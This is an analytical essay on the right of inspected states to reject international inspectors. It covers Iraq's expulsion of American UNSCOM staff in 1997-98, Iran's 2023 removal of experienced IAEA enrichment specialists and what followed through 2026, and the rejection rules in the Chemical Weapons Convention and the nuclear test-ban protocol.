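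Iraq had also agreed with the UN on the commission's status, privileges and immunities in an exchange of letters dated 6 and 17 May 1991, which the United Nations (2000) published in its Treaty Series. Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who led UNSCOM from 1997, said that a demand to exclude Americans was inconsistent with the agreements Iraq had already made. He also cited the UN's longstanding policy that no member state may decide who carries out the UN's work. The IAEA does let a state refuse individual officials, so this principle was evidently not universal among international inspectorates.

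### The expulsion of November 1997

By October 1997 UNSCOM had been working in Iraq for six years, and UN economic sanctions were to stay until it finished. That month UNSCOM reported that Iraq was still concealing important information. On 23 October the Council threatened to ban Iraqi officials from travelling abroad, but China, Egypt, France, Kenya and Russia abstained. Iraq blamed the United States and Britain for the resolution, and many observers thought it hoped to widen the split in the Council.

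On 29 October Tariq Aziz, Iraq's deputy prime minister, wrote to the Council's president that Iraq would keep cooperating provided that no American took part in UNSCOM activities in the country. Iraq also demanded an end to flights by the American U-2 reconnaissance plane that UNSCOM used. Early the next morning Iraqi officials refused entry to three Americans who had landed on a UN flight from Bahrain.

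Butler suspended operations and then announced that they would resume on 3 November with Americans included. Each day from 3 to 7 November, the teams drove to their sites and Iraqi officials refused to let the Americans in. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Collapse of Iraq-UNSCOM Relations* (1997) reports that no inspections took place on 3 November and that the pattern continued. Iraq also moved equipment that UNSCOM was monitoring, and somebody appeared to have covered or tampered with the monitoring cameras. Iraq said it had moved the equipment to protect it from an American attack. The explanation was not absurd, but UNSCOM lost track of equipment that could be used for weapons as well as civilian work.

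Three envoys from Secretary-General Kofi Annan failed to change Iraq's position. On 12 November the Council adopted resolution 1137, which condemned the refusals and imposed the travel ban on the officials responsible. This time the vote was unanimous. Iraq had offended even the states that had favored more lenient treatment. Portugal's ambassador called the refusal of inspectors by nationality intolerable, and Egypt's said that Iraq's lack of response had left him no option.

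The next day, Iraq expelled the six Americans among the roughly 40 inspectors in the country and told them to leave by the road to Jordan. Aziz told Annan that UNSCOM could carry on with its other staff and that Iraq would welcome replacements, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Condemns Iraq's Expulsion of Special Commission Members* (1997). Aziz said Butler would bear the responsibility if he withdrew the others.

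Aziz was in effect offering the terms Iraq had enjoyed with the IAEA. On paper, the offer would have left UNSCOM with 34 of its 40 inspectors. Butler withdrew everybody except a small office staff, temporarily giving up far more inspection than Iraq had asked him to. China and Russia reportedly criticised him for acting without consulting the Council.

Butler argued that a commission without Americans would have carried out Saddam Hussein's policy. He had earlier asked which country would be next, and suggested Britain. His fear was reasonable, because Aziz's letter gave no reason specific to any of the six, and the same hostility would have justified excluding the British, whom Iraq accused almost as much. If UNSCOM had replaced the six, it would have had little ground to refuse when Iraq objected to another nationality. But Butler's course gave Iraq a period without inspectors, which a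 state with something to hide may value more than a change of personnel.

On 20 November, Iraq agreed with Russia to accept the return of the commission with its full staff. The inspectors flew back the next day and resumed work on 22 November, according to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*. Iraq had not won any right to choose inspectors, but it had disrupted inspections for more than three weeks without needing a finding about any inspector.

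Iraq had long complained that Americans and Britons dominated UNSCOM, but nobody had yet examined whether its complaint about the number of Americans had merit. On the day the inspectors returned to Iraq, the commission's advisory board of commissioners met in emergency session and recommended that UNSCOM's teams become more international. The Council endorsed the board's conclusions on 3 December. Iraq's complaint therefore got a hearing as a result of the crisis, although the Council never described this as a concession.

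### Scott Ritter's team

The dispute returned within weeks, when Iraq announced on 12 January 1998 that it would not allow inspections by a team led by Scott Ritter, one of UNSCOM's chief inspectors. Ritter was a former US Marine who had helped to verify a missile treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. Iraq called him a spy and complained that his team had too many Americans and Britons. The next day it refused to send the Iraqi officials who normally accompanied inspectors, and Butler told Ritter not to go ahead without them, for safety reasons.

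Reports of the team's size differed widely. The Institute for Palestine Studies, citing American newspapers, lists nine Americans, five Britons, one Russian and one Australian. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Iraq-UNSCOM Relations Collapse Again as Renewed Conflict Looms* (1998) also gives nine Americans out of 16. *UNSCOM Chairman Defends Weapons Inspector's Impartiality* (Aita, 1998) reports that Butler told journalists the whole team had 44 people from 17 countries and Ritter's own group had 31 from 12.

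Both counts may be right. Butler explained that the group combined regular staff from Baghdad, inspectors who had come earlier in the month and experts who had arrived with Ritter on 11 January. The 16 were probably the new arrivals. If so, 14 of them came from the two countries that Iraq considered its enemies, while the full group of 31 was far more mixed. The nine Americans would make up 56 percent of the new arrivals but 29 percent of the full group, though the second figure would be higher if some of the other 15 were also American.

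A similar quarrel had taken place in November. Aziz claimed that Americans made up about 32 percent of UNSCOM's personnel, as IPS reported, while Butler put their share at 14 percent and said that Chile supplied the largest contingent, at 22 percent.

| Group | Size | American share | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors in Iraq, early November 1997 | About 40 | 15% (six people) | Disarmament Diplomacy |
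| UNSCOM's whole pool, November 1997 | About 180 | 14% (Butler) or 32% (Aziz) | Disarmament Diplomacy, IPS |
| Ritter's team, in newspaper reports of Iraq's complaint | 16 | 56% (nine people) | Institute for Palestine Studies |
| Ritter's group, as Butler described it | 31 | Not published | Aita |

These figures don't show who did the sensitive work. A commission could have many Chileans in support jobs and still let Americans choose the sites and interpret the photographs. Butler said that UNSCOM assembled teams based on its information, the sites and the skills required. This is a good rule for finding weapons, but it favours countries with large weapons programmes and intelligence services, which have the most people with those skills.

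The Council called Iraq's action unacceptable on 14 January. Annan acknowledged that the commissioners had suggested a better balance of nationalities, but insisted that only the UN and UNSCOM decided who took part. On 16 January China offered experts for the first time, and France and Russia offered more, but Iraq did not noticeably soften its position.

By then the argument about staff had merged with one over access to eight presidential sites, and the United States was preparing to use force. Annan went to Baghdad and signed a memorandum with Iraq on 23 February. Iraq again promised immediate and unrestricted access, and UNSCOM undertook to respect Iraq's legitimate concerns about security, sovereignty and dignity. The memorandum left UNSCOM free to choose its ordinary inspectors, but Iraq obtained a different procedure for the eight sites, which a special group would visit under a new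 commissioner appointed by Annan, Jayantha Dhanapala.

### The spying allegations

Iraq had said for years that UNSCOM's American staff were spies. Some facts supported its suspicion, though Iraq had obvious reasons to make the accusation whether or not it was true.

UNSCOM depended on national intelligence from its first months. In the summer of 1991 its first chairman, Rolf Ekeus, arranged to borrow the U-2 from the United States, and PBS notes that many people date the commission's reliance on intelligence agencies from that loan. Ritter, who ran the UNSCOM unit that investigated concealment, also used intelligence from other governments. According to a letter by Paul Leventhal and Steven Dolley of the Nuclear Control Institute, an American research group, he received information that a northern European government had obtained from three Iraqi defectors. One had sketched seven buildings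 where Iraq was supposedly hiding parts for nuclear weapons, and Ritter used U-2 photographs to locate five of them. The letter is in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's 2000 record.

Defenders of UNSCOM could point out that an inspectorate has to use intelligence from governments when the inspected state is lying. The commission had no satellites or agents of its own, and Iraq was unlikely to volunteer the locations of sites it was hiding. In Ritter's case, the information also went in the proper direction, from governments to the UN. Butler called him competent and truthful and said the charges against him were untrue.

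The more serious charge was that information also went from UNSCOM to governments that wanted it for their own purposes. EBSCO's *Iraq Disarmament Crisis Climaxes in Air Strikes*, in its account of the American and British bombing of Iraq in December 1998, mentions allegations that American intelligence had infiltrated the inspection teams. Early in 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's presence to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. American officials replied that their help had served the search for hidden weapons, and Butler denied that the commission had spied for anybody.

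The two accounts can be reconciled. Iraq's security services guarded the leadership and, in Ritter's view, also moved the hidden weapon parts. Anyone who listened to their radio traffic to find the parts would also have learned about the leadership's movements. UNSCOM could honestly have been looking for the parts while a government that supplied the equipment kept the information about the leadership. Iraq's grievance was therefore probably justified in part, though neither account shows that the six people it expelled in November 1997 were spies.

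Expelling Americans would not have helped much, because other governments also lent staff and shared intelligence, and a British or Australian inspector could have carried the same equipment. Iraq could reasonably have asked instead for control over the equipment and over who received its output. But UNSCOM's rules gave it no way to make that request without publicly accusing the commission, and few people would have believed the accusation from a government that was concealing weapons work.

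### UNMOVIC's staff

Inspectors left Iraq before the December 1998 bombing and did not return under UNSCOM. A year later, Council resolution 1284 replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), and Iraq still had no veto. Edward Walker, an American assistant secretary of state, told the Senate in March 2000 that the new body kept UNSCOM's broad mandate, including immediate and unconditional access to any site.

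The main change was in who employed the inspectors. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, became chairman on 1 March 2000 and said that his inspectors would have to be full-time UN employees. UNSCOM's experts had often been on loan from governments that still employed them and could expect them back. A UN employee owes his job to the UN and takes instructions from it. The IAEA's Board had settled on much the same principle in 1961. The change addressed the source of Iraq's complaint better than a ban on Americans would have, since it applied to every nationality and left the choice of inspectors to the chairman.

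It could not remove the problem entirely. Richter had been a full-time international official too, and he had still written to the American mission.

Milhollin thought the reform would sacrifice too much expertise. UNSCOM's veterans knew Iraq's weapons programmes better than anyone, but Blix planned to use them only during a transition, without promising them permanent posts. Milhollin urged the United States to press Blix to keep them and argued that the UN should not drop them to please Saddam Hussein. He had a point, because replacing experienced inspectors for the sake of impartiality can weaken a team as much as a state's objections would. But he was a critic of Blix, whose IAEA inspectors had missed the secret programme before 1991, and he did not say how the UN could keep the veterans and still convince others that it had cut its ties with their governments.

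Milhollin also complained about how Blix got the job. He said the United States had preferred Ekeus, but Russia and France wanted Blix because they expected him to be easier on Iraq. If so, Iraq's sympathisers had some influence over the choice of the inspectorate's head, which matters more than many objections to individual inspectors.

Iraq's case supports only a limited conclusion about the veto. Before 1991, the veto probably excluded some inspectors who might have asked awkward questions, but weak access limited inspections more. After 1991, Iraq could not legally remove any inspectors, and UNSCOM found far more than the IAEA had, mainly because it could go almost anywhere. But when Iraq had a complaint about its inspectors that deserved an answer, it could take it only to the Security Council, where the governments it accused of spying had permanent seats.

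## Iran's removal of experienced nuclear inspectors

Iran's safeguards agreement with the IAEA, in force since 1974, gives it the ordinary open-ended right to object to inspectors, whereas the Security Council took away Iraq's say over its inspectors in 1991. In September 2023 Iran used this right to remove several of the inspectors who knew its uranium enrichment plants best, and there is no sign that any of them has returned.

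Iran had refused inspectors before. In January 2007, a month after the Security Council first imposed sanctions over its nuclear programme, it refused 38 at once. In June 2010 it barred two more, whom it accused of filing a false report about a laboratory in Tehran. The agency stood by the two and complained later that year that Iran's repeated objections to experienced inspectors were hampering its work.

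From January 2016 to February 2021, Iran provisionally applied the additional protocol, under which a state accepts inspectors by default, and then returned to the older rule. The change made little difference to what followed, because Iran stated its objections openly.

### The letter of 16 September 2023

The removals came during a long dispute about undeclared nuclear work. In 2019 and 2020 the IAEA found particles of processed uranium at three places Iran had never declared, and by 2023 Iran had offered a possible explanation for only one of them. In a joint statement in March 2023, Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, and Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, promised a "spirit of collaboration". Iran let the agency install cameras in workshops that make centrifuge parts, but withheld the recordings. By September progress had stopped, and the United States,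 Britain, France and Germany led a call at the agency's Board for Iran to cooperate immediately.

Iran's letter reached the agency on Saturday of the same week. Grossi (2023) replied within hours in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*. He wrote that Iran had withdrawn the designation of "several" inspectors who had unique knowledge of enrichment technology and had done essential work at its enrichment plants. Iran had removed another experienced inspector shortly before. Grossi wrote that Iran had now removed about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors designated for the country.

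He did not publish the inspectors' names, their number or the size of the core group. If "several" people made up about a third of the group, it probably had no more than two or three dozen members. Outsiders cannot check the one-third figure because the agency alone decided who belonged to the group. But Iran never disputed that the inspectors it removed were experienced.

The agency did not publish the inspectors' nationalities either. Dawn (2023), a Pakistani newspaper, cited a diplomat in Vienna for the claim that Iran had removed every French and German member of the inspection team, which already had no American or British members. On 4 October an Iranian newspaper reported Eslami as saying that the inspectors came from three European countries that "regularly demonstrated harsh political behaviors". The third country was presumably Britain, which usually acts with France and Germany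 on Iran. Both accounts could be true if Eslami meant the governments that Iran wanted to punish and only two of them still had inspectors on the team.

Iran removed inspectors who were already at work because it disliked what their governments had done. Eslami's explanation concerned those governments, and he did not accuse any of the inspectors of spying, bias or bad manners. The American ban on inspectors from listed countries is also based on nationality, but Congress wrote it into law in advance, and it does not depend on how a government votes in Vienna.

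### The legal exchange

Grossi conceded from the first day that Iran's agreement "formally permitted" the removals, but he objected to how Iran had used the right. In his November 2023 report to the IAEA Board, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (GOV/2023/58), he called the link between governments' statements and the removal of their nationals "extreme and unjustified", because it made the agency's technical work depend on Iran's view of other states' politics.

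He also called Iran's stance "unprecedented". The word cannot refer to the number of inspectors removed, because Iran had refused far more in 2007. It may fit Iran's open admission that it chose which inspectors to remove based on their governments' behaviour.

In his letter to Eslami of 31 October, Grossi invoked Article 9(a)(iii) of Iran's agreement, the clause on repeated refusals. He wrote that the sudden withdrawals adversely affected inspections and risked impeding them, and he asked Iran to let the inspectors continue. He did not say that the refusals "would impede" inspections, which is the test in the clause. The letter was therefore a warning that he might go to the Board, without a formal referral.

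Eslami's reply arrived on 15 November, the day Grossi issued his report. He said Iran was within its rights and that Grossi's claim about impeding inspections "is not compelling and lacks any legal basis". He also said he was "exploring possibilities" to meet the request.

A week later Iran published a harder answer in a note that the IAEA circulated at its request as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023), INFCIRC/1159. Iran described objecting to inspectors as its "sovereign prerogative", both when the agency proposes them and at any later time. It denied that using this right affected inspections, directly or indirectly. In support, it said that 119 inspectors were still designated for Iran and that on 30 October it had approved eight new ones proposed by the agency. Iran also complained that Grossi should report "factually and not sentimentally",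 and that "strongly condemn" was not professional language.

The text of the safeguards agreement supported Iran's position, because it gives Iran an open-ended right to object to inspectors. Grossi's appeal to the joint statement of March 2023 was weak, because the sentence he cited for its promise of collaboration also promised respect for Iran's rights under the safeguards agreement, as Iran pointed out.

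His better argument, though untested, was that a state's lawful objections can together breach its duty to cooperate. He never used it to claim formally that Iran had broken the agreement by removing the inspectors.

### Why 119 and one third can both be right

The 119 inspectors were everyone Iran had agreed to admit. Grossi's figure of one third referred to a much smaller group of specialists among them, so a state can remove a third of the specialists and barely shorten the full list.

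Suppose Iran removed eight inspectors, all from a core group of 24. The true number is not public. If the 119 already included the eight newcomers, the list would have had 119 names before the removals, 111 after them and 119 again once Iran approved the new inspectors. Iran could then truthfully report no loss in the total, while the core group would have fallen from 24 to 16, which also matches Grossi's description.

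The eight newcomers seem not to have replaced the experience the agency lost, since a year later it was still asking Iran to accept four more "experienced" inspectors. They may have known enrichment well, as the agency presumably proposed people it considered qualified, but an inspector who is new to Iran does not know how a particular plant looked the year before.

A list of designated inspectors is also much longer than the team that does the work. The 119 names equal more than two fifths of the agency's core group of about 275 inspectors worldwide, and many of the 119 probably went to Iran rarely or never. In the invented example, the 16 remaining specialists would have to travel 50% more often to do the work of 24, or the agency would have to send some teams without a specialist. This is one way the removals could have upset what Grossi called "normal planning" even if no inspection was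 short of people.

Such knowledge was needed earlier in 2023, when the agency found uranium particles enriched up to 83.7 percent at one of Iran's declared plants. Iran was openly enriching to 60 percent, and weapons-grade uranium is about 90 percent. The particles could have come from a brief fluctuation in the centrifuges or from a deliberate step towards a bomb. The agency eventually concluded that Iran's information was "not inconsistent" with its explanation. That judgement requires people who understand how linked centrifuges behave, and having more inspectors on the list does not replace that expertise.

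Iran therefore used its figures to answer a claim Grossi had not made, that too few inspectors were left. But neither of Grossi's figures measures competence directly, and he did not estimate how much more likely a violation was to go unnoticed.

### The missing evidence of a lost result

No public IAEA document seems to name an inspection the agency cancelled or delayed, or a measurement it missed, because of the removals. Grossi repeated that the removals affected the agency's work "directly and seriously", particularly at the enrichment plants, but gave no example.

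The agency also obtained important results without the removed inspectors. On 16 November 2024, it verified at the Fordow and Natanz enrichment plants that Iran had begun preparing to stop adding to its stock of uranium enriched up to 60 percent. When Iran instead raised production at Fordow the next month, it accepted more frequent and intensive checks there. Before the attacks of June 2025, the agency had verified about 98 percent of its estimate of Iran's stock of this uranium (432.9 of 440.9 kilograms).

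The IAEA's comprehensive assessment of May 2025 listed the withdrawal of experienced inspectors among the ways Iran obstructed verification. But it also acknowledged that Iran still cooperated on routine safeguards and that the agency was making a large verification effort in the country. Iran quoted this second passage in the *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General*, another text that Iran wrote and the agency published.

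Several of the worst gaps in the agency's knowledge arose because Iran stopped applying the 2015 nuclear deal and the additional protocol in February 2021, not because it removed inspectors. The agency lost track of Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges and their main parts when Iran stopped applying the deal, and its visits to undeclared places ended when Iran stopped applying the protocol. The removed inspectors had also worked without this access.

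Iran declared its enrichment plant at Isfahan only on 12 June 2025, but this does not prove that removing the inspectors did harm. They worked at declared plants, and no public evidence suggests that they would have found an undeclared one.

The lack of a documented loss is weak evidence that there was none, because an inspector who overlooks a change in the piping cannot report it, and the agency keeps most details of its inspections confidential. At most, the public evidence supports the claim that the removals probably made inspectors less likely to notice something subtle at the enrichment plants, though nobody has shown that there was anything to notice.

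### The Board and the four proposed inspectors

Three days after the removals, France, Germany, Britain and the United States demanded that Iran reverse them immediately. In the German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint Statement on Iran’s De-Designation of Experienced IAEA Inspectors* (2023), they promised to respond based on further reporting from Grossi about the removals' impact. Their response therefore depended on evidence that the agency could hardly make public.

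Almost nine months later, on 5 June 2024, the Board adopted a resolution that, among other demands, called on Iran to "reverse its withdrawal of the designations of several experienced Agency inspectors". According to Grossi's summary in the February 2025 edition of the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the Board reserved its strongest legal wording, "essential and urgent", for the unexplained uranium particles, and only "called upon" Iran to take the inspectors back.

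The Board does not appear to have found that Iran's refusals impeded inspections, and it attached no consequence to them. The agreement does not define "appropriate action" on repeated refusals, so one could argue that this call qualified, but that is a generous reading. Eslami told Grossi the same month that Iran's position on the inspectors was unchanged and "will remain as it is".

Grossi then tried to get Iran to accept other experienced inspectors. He visited Tehran on 14 November 2024 and reported in a statement to the Board (IAEA, 2024) that Iran had agreed to consider four. He welcomed this as an answer to the agency's concerns. Iran had not committed to accepting the four, however, and accepting them would not have reinstated anyone it had removed.

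The day after Grossi's statement, the Board passed another resolution on Iran, asking him for the comprehensive assessment that he delivered the following May. The agency formally proposed the four inspectors on 12 December, and Iran had 30 days to reply. In a letter dated 16 December, Iran declined all four and blamed developments around the Board's November session for spoiling the two sides' joint efforts. As in 2023, its stated reason did not concern the candidates. Grossi wrote that he deeply regretted the decision.

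By then Iran had turned down experienced inspectors at least three times in under two years, counting the single removal before September 2023, so the refusals were repeated in the ordinary sense of the word. Grossi still made no public referral under the clause, perhaps because he expected more from talks with Iran, whose foreign minister was about to raise the possibility of another visit.

The sequence also shows how an open-ended right to reject inspectors gives a state leverage in negotiations. Iran withdrew its consent to inspectors after its critics spoke up at the Board, offered to consider new ones when relations improved, and dropped the offer after the next resolution. The Board could therefore criticise Iran only at some risk to the agency's inspections. Iran would reply that Western governments knew a deal was close in November 2024 and pushed their resolution through anyway.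 This objection has some merit, but the inspectors had no part in the dispute.

### Two inspectors and some pages from Fordow

Iran's next objection was to something inspectors had done. At the end of an inspection at Fordow on 14 May 2025, agency staff kept some pages of a document describing the plant's design and took them to Vienna, when they should have left them in the agency's office at the plant. The agency returned the pages on 26 May and told Iran the next day that it regretted the oversight. The September 2025 edition of the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) gives this account and adds that the pages described part of the interior but contained nothing that compromised the plant's security.

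On 14 August Iran wrote that two inspectors had breached the safeguards agreement, and it objected to their continued designation. The agency called this unjustified because nobody had broken confidentiality.

Iran had a better reason here than in 2023. It named an act and the people responsible, and the agency admitted the act was a mistake. The penalty still looks harsh for a mistake the agency had corrected within two weeks. Iran also did not object until eleven weeks after the agency's letter. By then Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites, including Fordow, so a description of the plant's interior must have looked more dangerous in August than in May. There is no public evidence that the pages reached either attacker.

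The objection also had no immediate effect on inspections, because by August 2025 no inspector could get into Fordow.

### The loss of access after the attacks

Israel began its attacks on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three nuclear facilities on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and Iran agreed that this was necessary for safety. By the end of June the agency had decided to withdraw all its inspectors, though Iran had not expelled them.

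On 2 July 2025 Iran's president signed a law that suspended cooperation with the IAEA until the country's Supreme National Security Council found that certain conditions had been met. Grossi answered that no state can suspend its safeguards agreement. In September he and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. However, the November edition of the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) describes a letter in which Iran reminded the agency that any cooperation still needed the council's approval. On 20 November the Board adopted a new resolution on Iran, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated the same day.

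Even so, inspectors got into most of the undamaged sites over the following months. The February 2026 edition of the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) covers all 22 facilities that Iran has declared:

| Declared facilities | Number | Inspected between the June 2025 attacks and late February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 13 | 12 |
| Attacked, with nuclear material inside | 7 | None |
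| Research reactor at Khondab, attacked during construction | 1 | None |
| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | 1 | None |

Inspectors visited every undamaged facility except a power plant in early construction, which held no nuclear material. The facilities they could not enter included all four of Iran's declared enrichment plants, where the removed specialists would have been most useful.

This pattern reflects the bombing and Iran's security concerns, and has little to do with who the inspectors were. Iran could have accepted every inspector the agency proposed and still kept them all out of Fordow, or opened Fordow and still rejected the French and German specialists. Its agreement with the agency allows it to reject inspectors but not to close a plant to inspection. Accounts that treat the 2023 removals as the start of the present blackout conflate two decisions that Iran made for different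 reasons and under different rules.

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the IAEA once more stopped its inspections. Since then it has inspected only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, on 1 to 3 June and 12 to 15 September. Bushehr runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5 percent and is among the less worrying sites in Iran's programme. In its June report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the agency acknowledged that it could not establish the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium.

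### Iran's position in late 2026

On 9 September 2026 the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in 20 years according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) puts the vote at 23 to three, with eight abstentions. The Board had put off this step since June 2025, when it found that Iran had breached its agreement because of undeclared nuclear material and that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material.

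Neither finding was based on the refusal of inspectors. Farrey (2026), in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, made the case for the referral on behalf of the four Western governments. She cited the lack of access and information, the unexplained past activities and Iran's failure to apply the additional protocol, among other things, but did not mention the removed inspectors. The Board chose to act on the larger failures, for which it had clearer legal grounds and better evidence.

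Iran has also changed its conditions for letting inspectors back. PressTV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026) reported that in August Eslami wanted an approved protocol for inspecting sites under wartime conditions before the agency could enter the damaged ones. In November Iran told the agency that talks on resuming inspections could not proceed while the American president was threatening further attacks. It also protested against an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran said it still had a "firm commitment" to full safeguards once conditions permit.

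The agency replied that it could return at short notice and suggested gradual steps. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency was particularly worried about the new plant at Isfahan because it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material. Its inspectors had been due there on the day the bombing began. At the Board's meeting on 19 November, the four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" and repeated that no technical obstacle kept inspectors out.

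Iran argued at that meeting that the United States, as a Board member, would inevitably learn what inspectors found, and that nobody could guarantee the findings "would not be used for further attacks" (quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran has been bombed twice in nine months, so it has reason to worry about this. But the right to object to inspectors cannot solve the problem, because even a team made up only of people Iran trusted would send its findings to Vienna, and the agency would report on them to the Board. Confidentiality rules and limits on what the agency tells its members would do more, though they would also weaken the Board's ability to enforce.

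The removals of 2023 may matter most if the agency gets back in. Its inspectors would have to find and measure about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium that nobody outside Iran has checked since June 2025, and work out which centrifuges survived in the wrecked plants. Inspectors who knew those plants before the attacks would be very useful, but Iran can still refuse to admit them.

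## Treaties that limit when and why an inspector may be rejected

Iran could remove the IAEA's enrichment specialists because its safeguards agreement doesn't limit when or why it may object to an inspector. Other arms control treaties limit one or the other. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear test-ban treaty, a state may reject an inspector for any reason, but only before it receives notice that the inspector is coming. Under the missile treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, a government could object to an inspector even at the last minute, but in most cases only on listed grounds.

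Suppose an inspection is due tomorrow and the state wants to exclude Ms Weber, by far the team's best specialist. Under the ordinary IAEA agreement, the state can object to her by letter today, and the agency must leave her off the team.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, an organisation in The Hague sends inspectors to members' chemical plants and weapons stores. The rules on these inspectors are in Part II of the convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, usually called the Verification Annex. The annex is as binding as the convention's articles, according to the American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production*, so all members have the same rules.

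Under paragraphs 1 and 2, the organisation's Technical Secretariat sends each state a list of proposed inspectors with their names, nationalities, ranks and qualifications. The state must acknowledge the list immediately and then has 30 days to reject anyone on it in writing. It does not have to give a reason. Anyone it has not rejected by then counts as designated, so acceptance is the default. The IAEA's Additional Protocol allows three times as long.

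The 30-day deadline has a small weakness because it runs from the state's acknowledgement of the list, not from delivery. A state that never acknowledged the list would breach the annex, but it could argue that the 30 days had not started.

The state may also object to an inspector who is already designated, again without giving a reason, but under paragraph 4 the objection takes effect only 30 days after the Secretariat receives it. Under paragraph 5, once the organisation has notified a state of an inspection, the state may not try to remove anyone named on the team for that inspection.

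These two paragraphs protect Ms Weber well. The notice of an inspection must name the inspectors, so the state learns that she is coming just as it loses the right to stop her. If the state guesses that she will come and objects before the notice arrives, she can still take part tomorrow, because she remains designated for another 30 days. The state can at most prevent her from returning after this visit.

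The state also cannot easily stop an inspector by refusing her a visa, because it should already have given her a multiple-entry visa, valid for at least two years, within 30 days of acknowledging the list of inspectors. When the team arrives, the state must let it in immediately and, where necessary, help it reach the site within 12 hours.

The rules are much weaker against a state that plans ahead. It can reject Ms Weber when her name first appears on a list, or remove her two months before any inspection. If these rules had applied to Iran, its letter of 16 September 2023 would have removed the inspectors in mid-October instead of immediately. The agency would have gained a month to train successors or send the specialists on a last visit, but it would still have lost those specialists.

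Paragraphs 6 and 7 are meant to deal with this. A state must accept enough inspectors for the Secretariat to rotate them and still have enough available. If the Director-General thinks that rejections leave too few inspectors or "otherwise" hamper the Secretariat's work, he must refer the matter to the Executive Council, a committee of member states.

This clause is stronger than the IAEA's clause on repeated refusal. The Director-General needs only to form an opinion, which a single refusal may be enough to justify, and he must then refer the matter. The word "otherwise" also lets him object to a loss of expertise when the number of inspectors looks sufficient. That would have helped Grossi at the IAEA when Iran answered his complaint about specialists by pointing to the 119 inspectors designated for Iran.

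However, paragraph 7 covers the "non-acceptance of proposed inspectors", so a state that had accepted Ms Weber and later removed her could argue that she was no longer a proposed inspector and that the Director-General had nothing to refer. He could respond by citing paragraph 6, which concerns the number of inspectors "accepted by and designated to" a state and so seems to cover later removals too. Part II also does not specify what the Executive Council should do with a referral. Syria's refusal of one chemical weapons expert shows the importance of this omission.

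### The test-ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. It is not in force because several of the 44 named states that must ratify it first, including the United States and China, have not done so. No inspections have therefore taken place under it, and its rules on inspectors are untested.

The protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not yet entered into force, closely follows the chemical weapons rules (CTBTO, 2022). A state has 30 days to reject anyone on the initial list of inspectors, and anyone it has not rejected by then counts as accepted (paragraph 18). Later objections take effect after 30 days (paragraph 22), and a state cannot object once it has received notice of an inspection (paragraph 23). The Director-General must refer refusals that hamper inspections to the Executive Council (paragraph 24).

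The American government's commentary on the protocol, *On-Site Inspections*, says that without the bar, a state about to face an inspection could reject inspectors to delay, hinder or prevent it. It describes the referral to the Council as a way of dealing with abuse of the right of rejection. It also points out that the protocol sets no minimum number of inspectors that a state must accept, so the Director-General would have to argue each case.

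Ms Weber could therefore come tomorrow under this treaty too. If she had no visa, the state would have to issue one within 48 hours of her application, or immediately when the team arrived at the border. It could not use a slow consulate as an excuse, because the team could get visas at the border.

A state that acted a few days earlier might do better than under the chemical weapons rules, because inspections under the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty can last for months. Inspectors would have 60 days from the Council's approval to search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres for signs of an explosion, and the Council could add up to 70 more. The state would probably see the inspection coming, because the *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* requires a request to give the results of earlier consultations or explain why there were none.

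If the state objects to Ms Weber the day before it receives the notice, the bar does not yet apply, so the objection is valid and her designation ends 30 days later. Only designated inspectors may inspect, so she would presumably have to leave with as many as 100 days of the inspection left. The Director-General could rightly argue that this defeats the purpose of the bar, but the wording seems to favour the state. The drafters could have prevented this by providing that an inspector named for an inspection remains designated until it ends.

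The test-ban treaty lets both governments and the Director-General nominate inspectors. A government must report when one of its nominees can no longer do the job, and according to the American commentary, it could withdraw a nominee simply by making such a report. A state that disliked Ms Weber could therefore press her government to withdraw her without putting an objection on the record.

### Nationals of the accusing state

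Both treaties settle one common objection to an inspector's nationality in advance. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that suspects another of cheating can request a "challenge inspection", and Part X of the Verification Annex bars nationals of the requesting and inspected states from the team. Paragraph 9 of the test-ban protocol applies the same rule to all its inspections. According to the American commentary, the rule is meant to ensure objectivity and avoid even the appearance of favouritism towards either side.

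The rule removes an inspected state's best reason for objecting to inspectors of a particular nationality. Had it applied to Iraq in 1997, a request for an inspection from the United States would have automatically kept Americans off the team. Iraq would then have had to explain its objections to inspectors from other countries.

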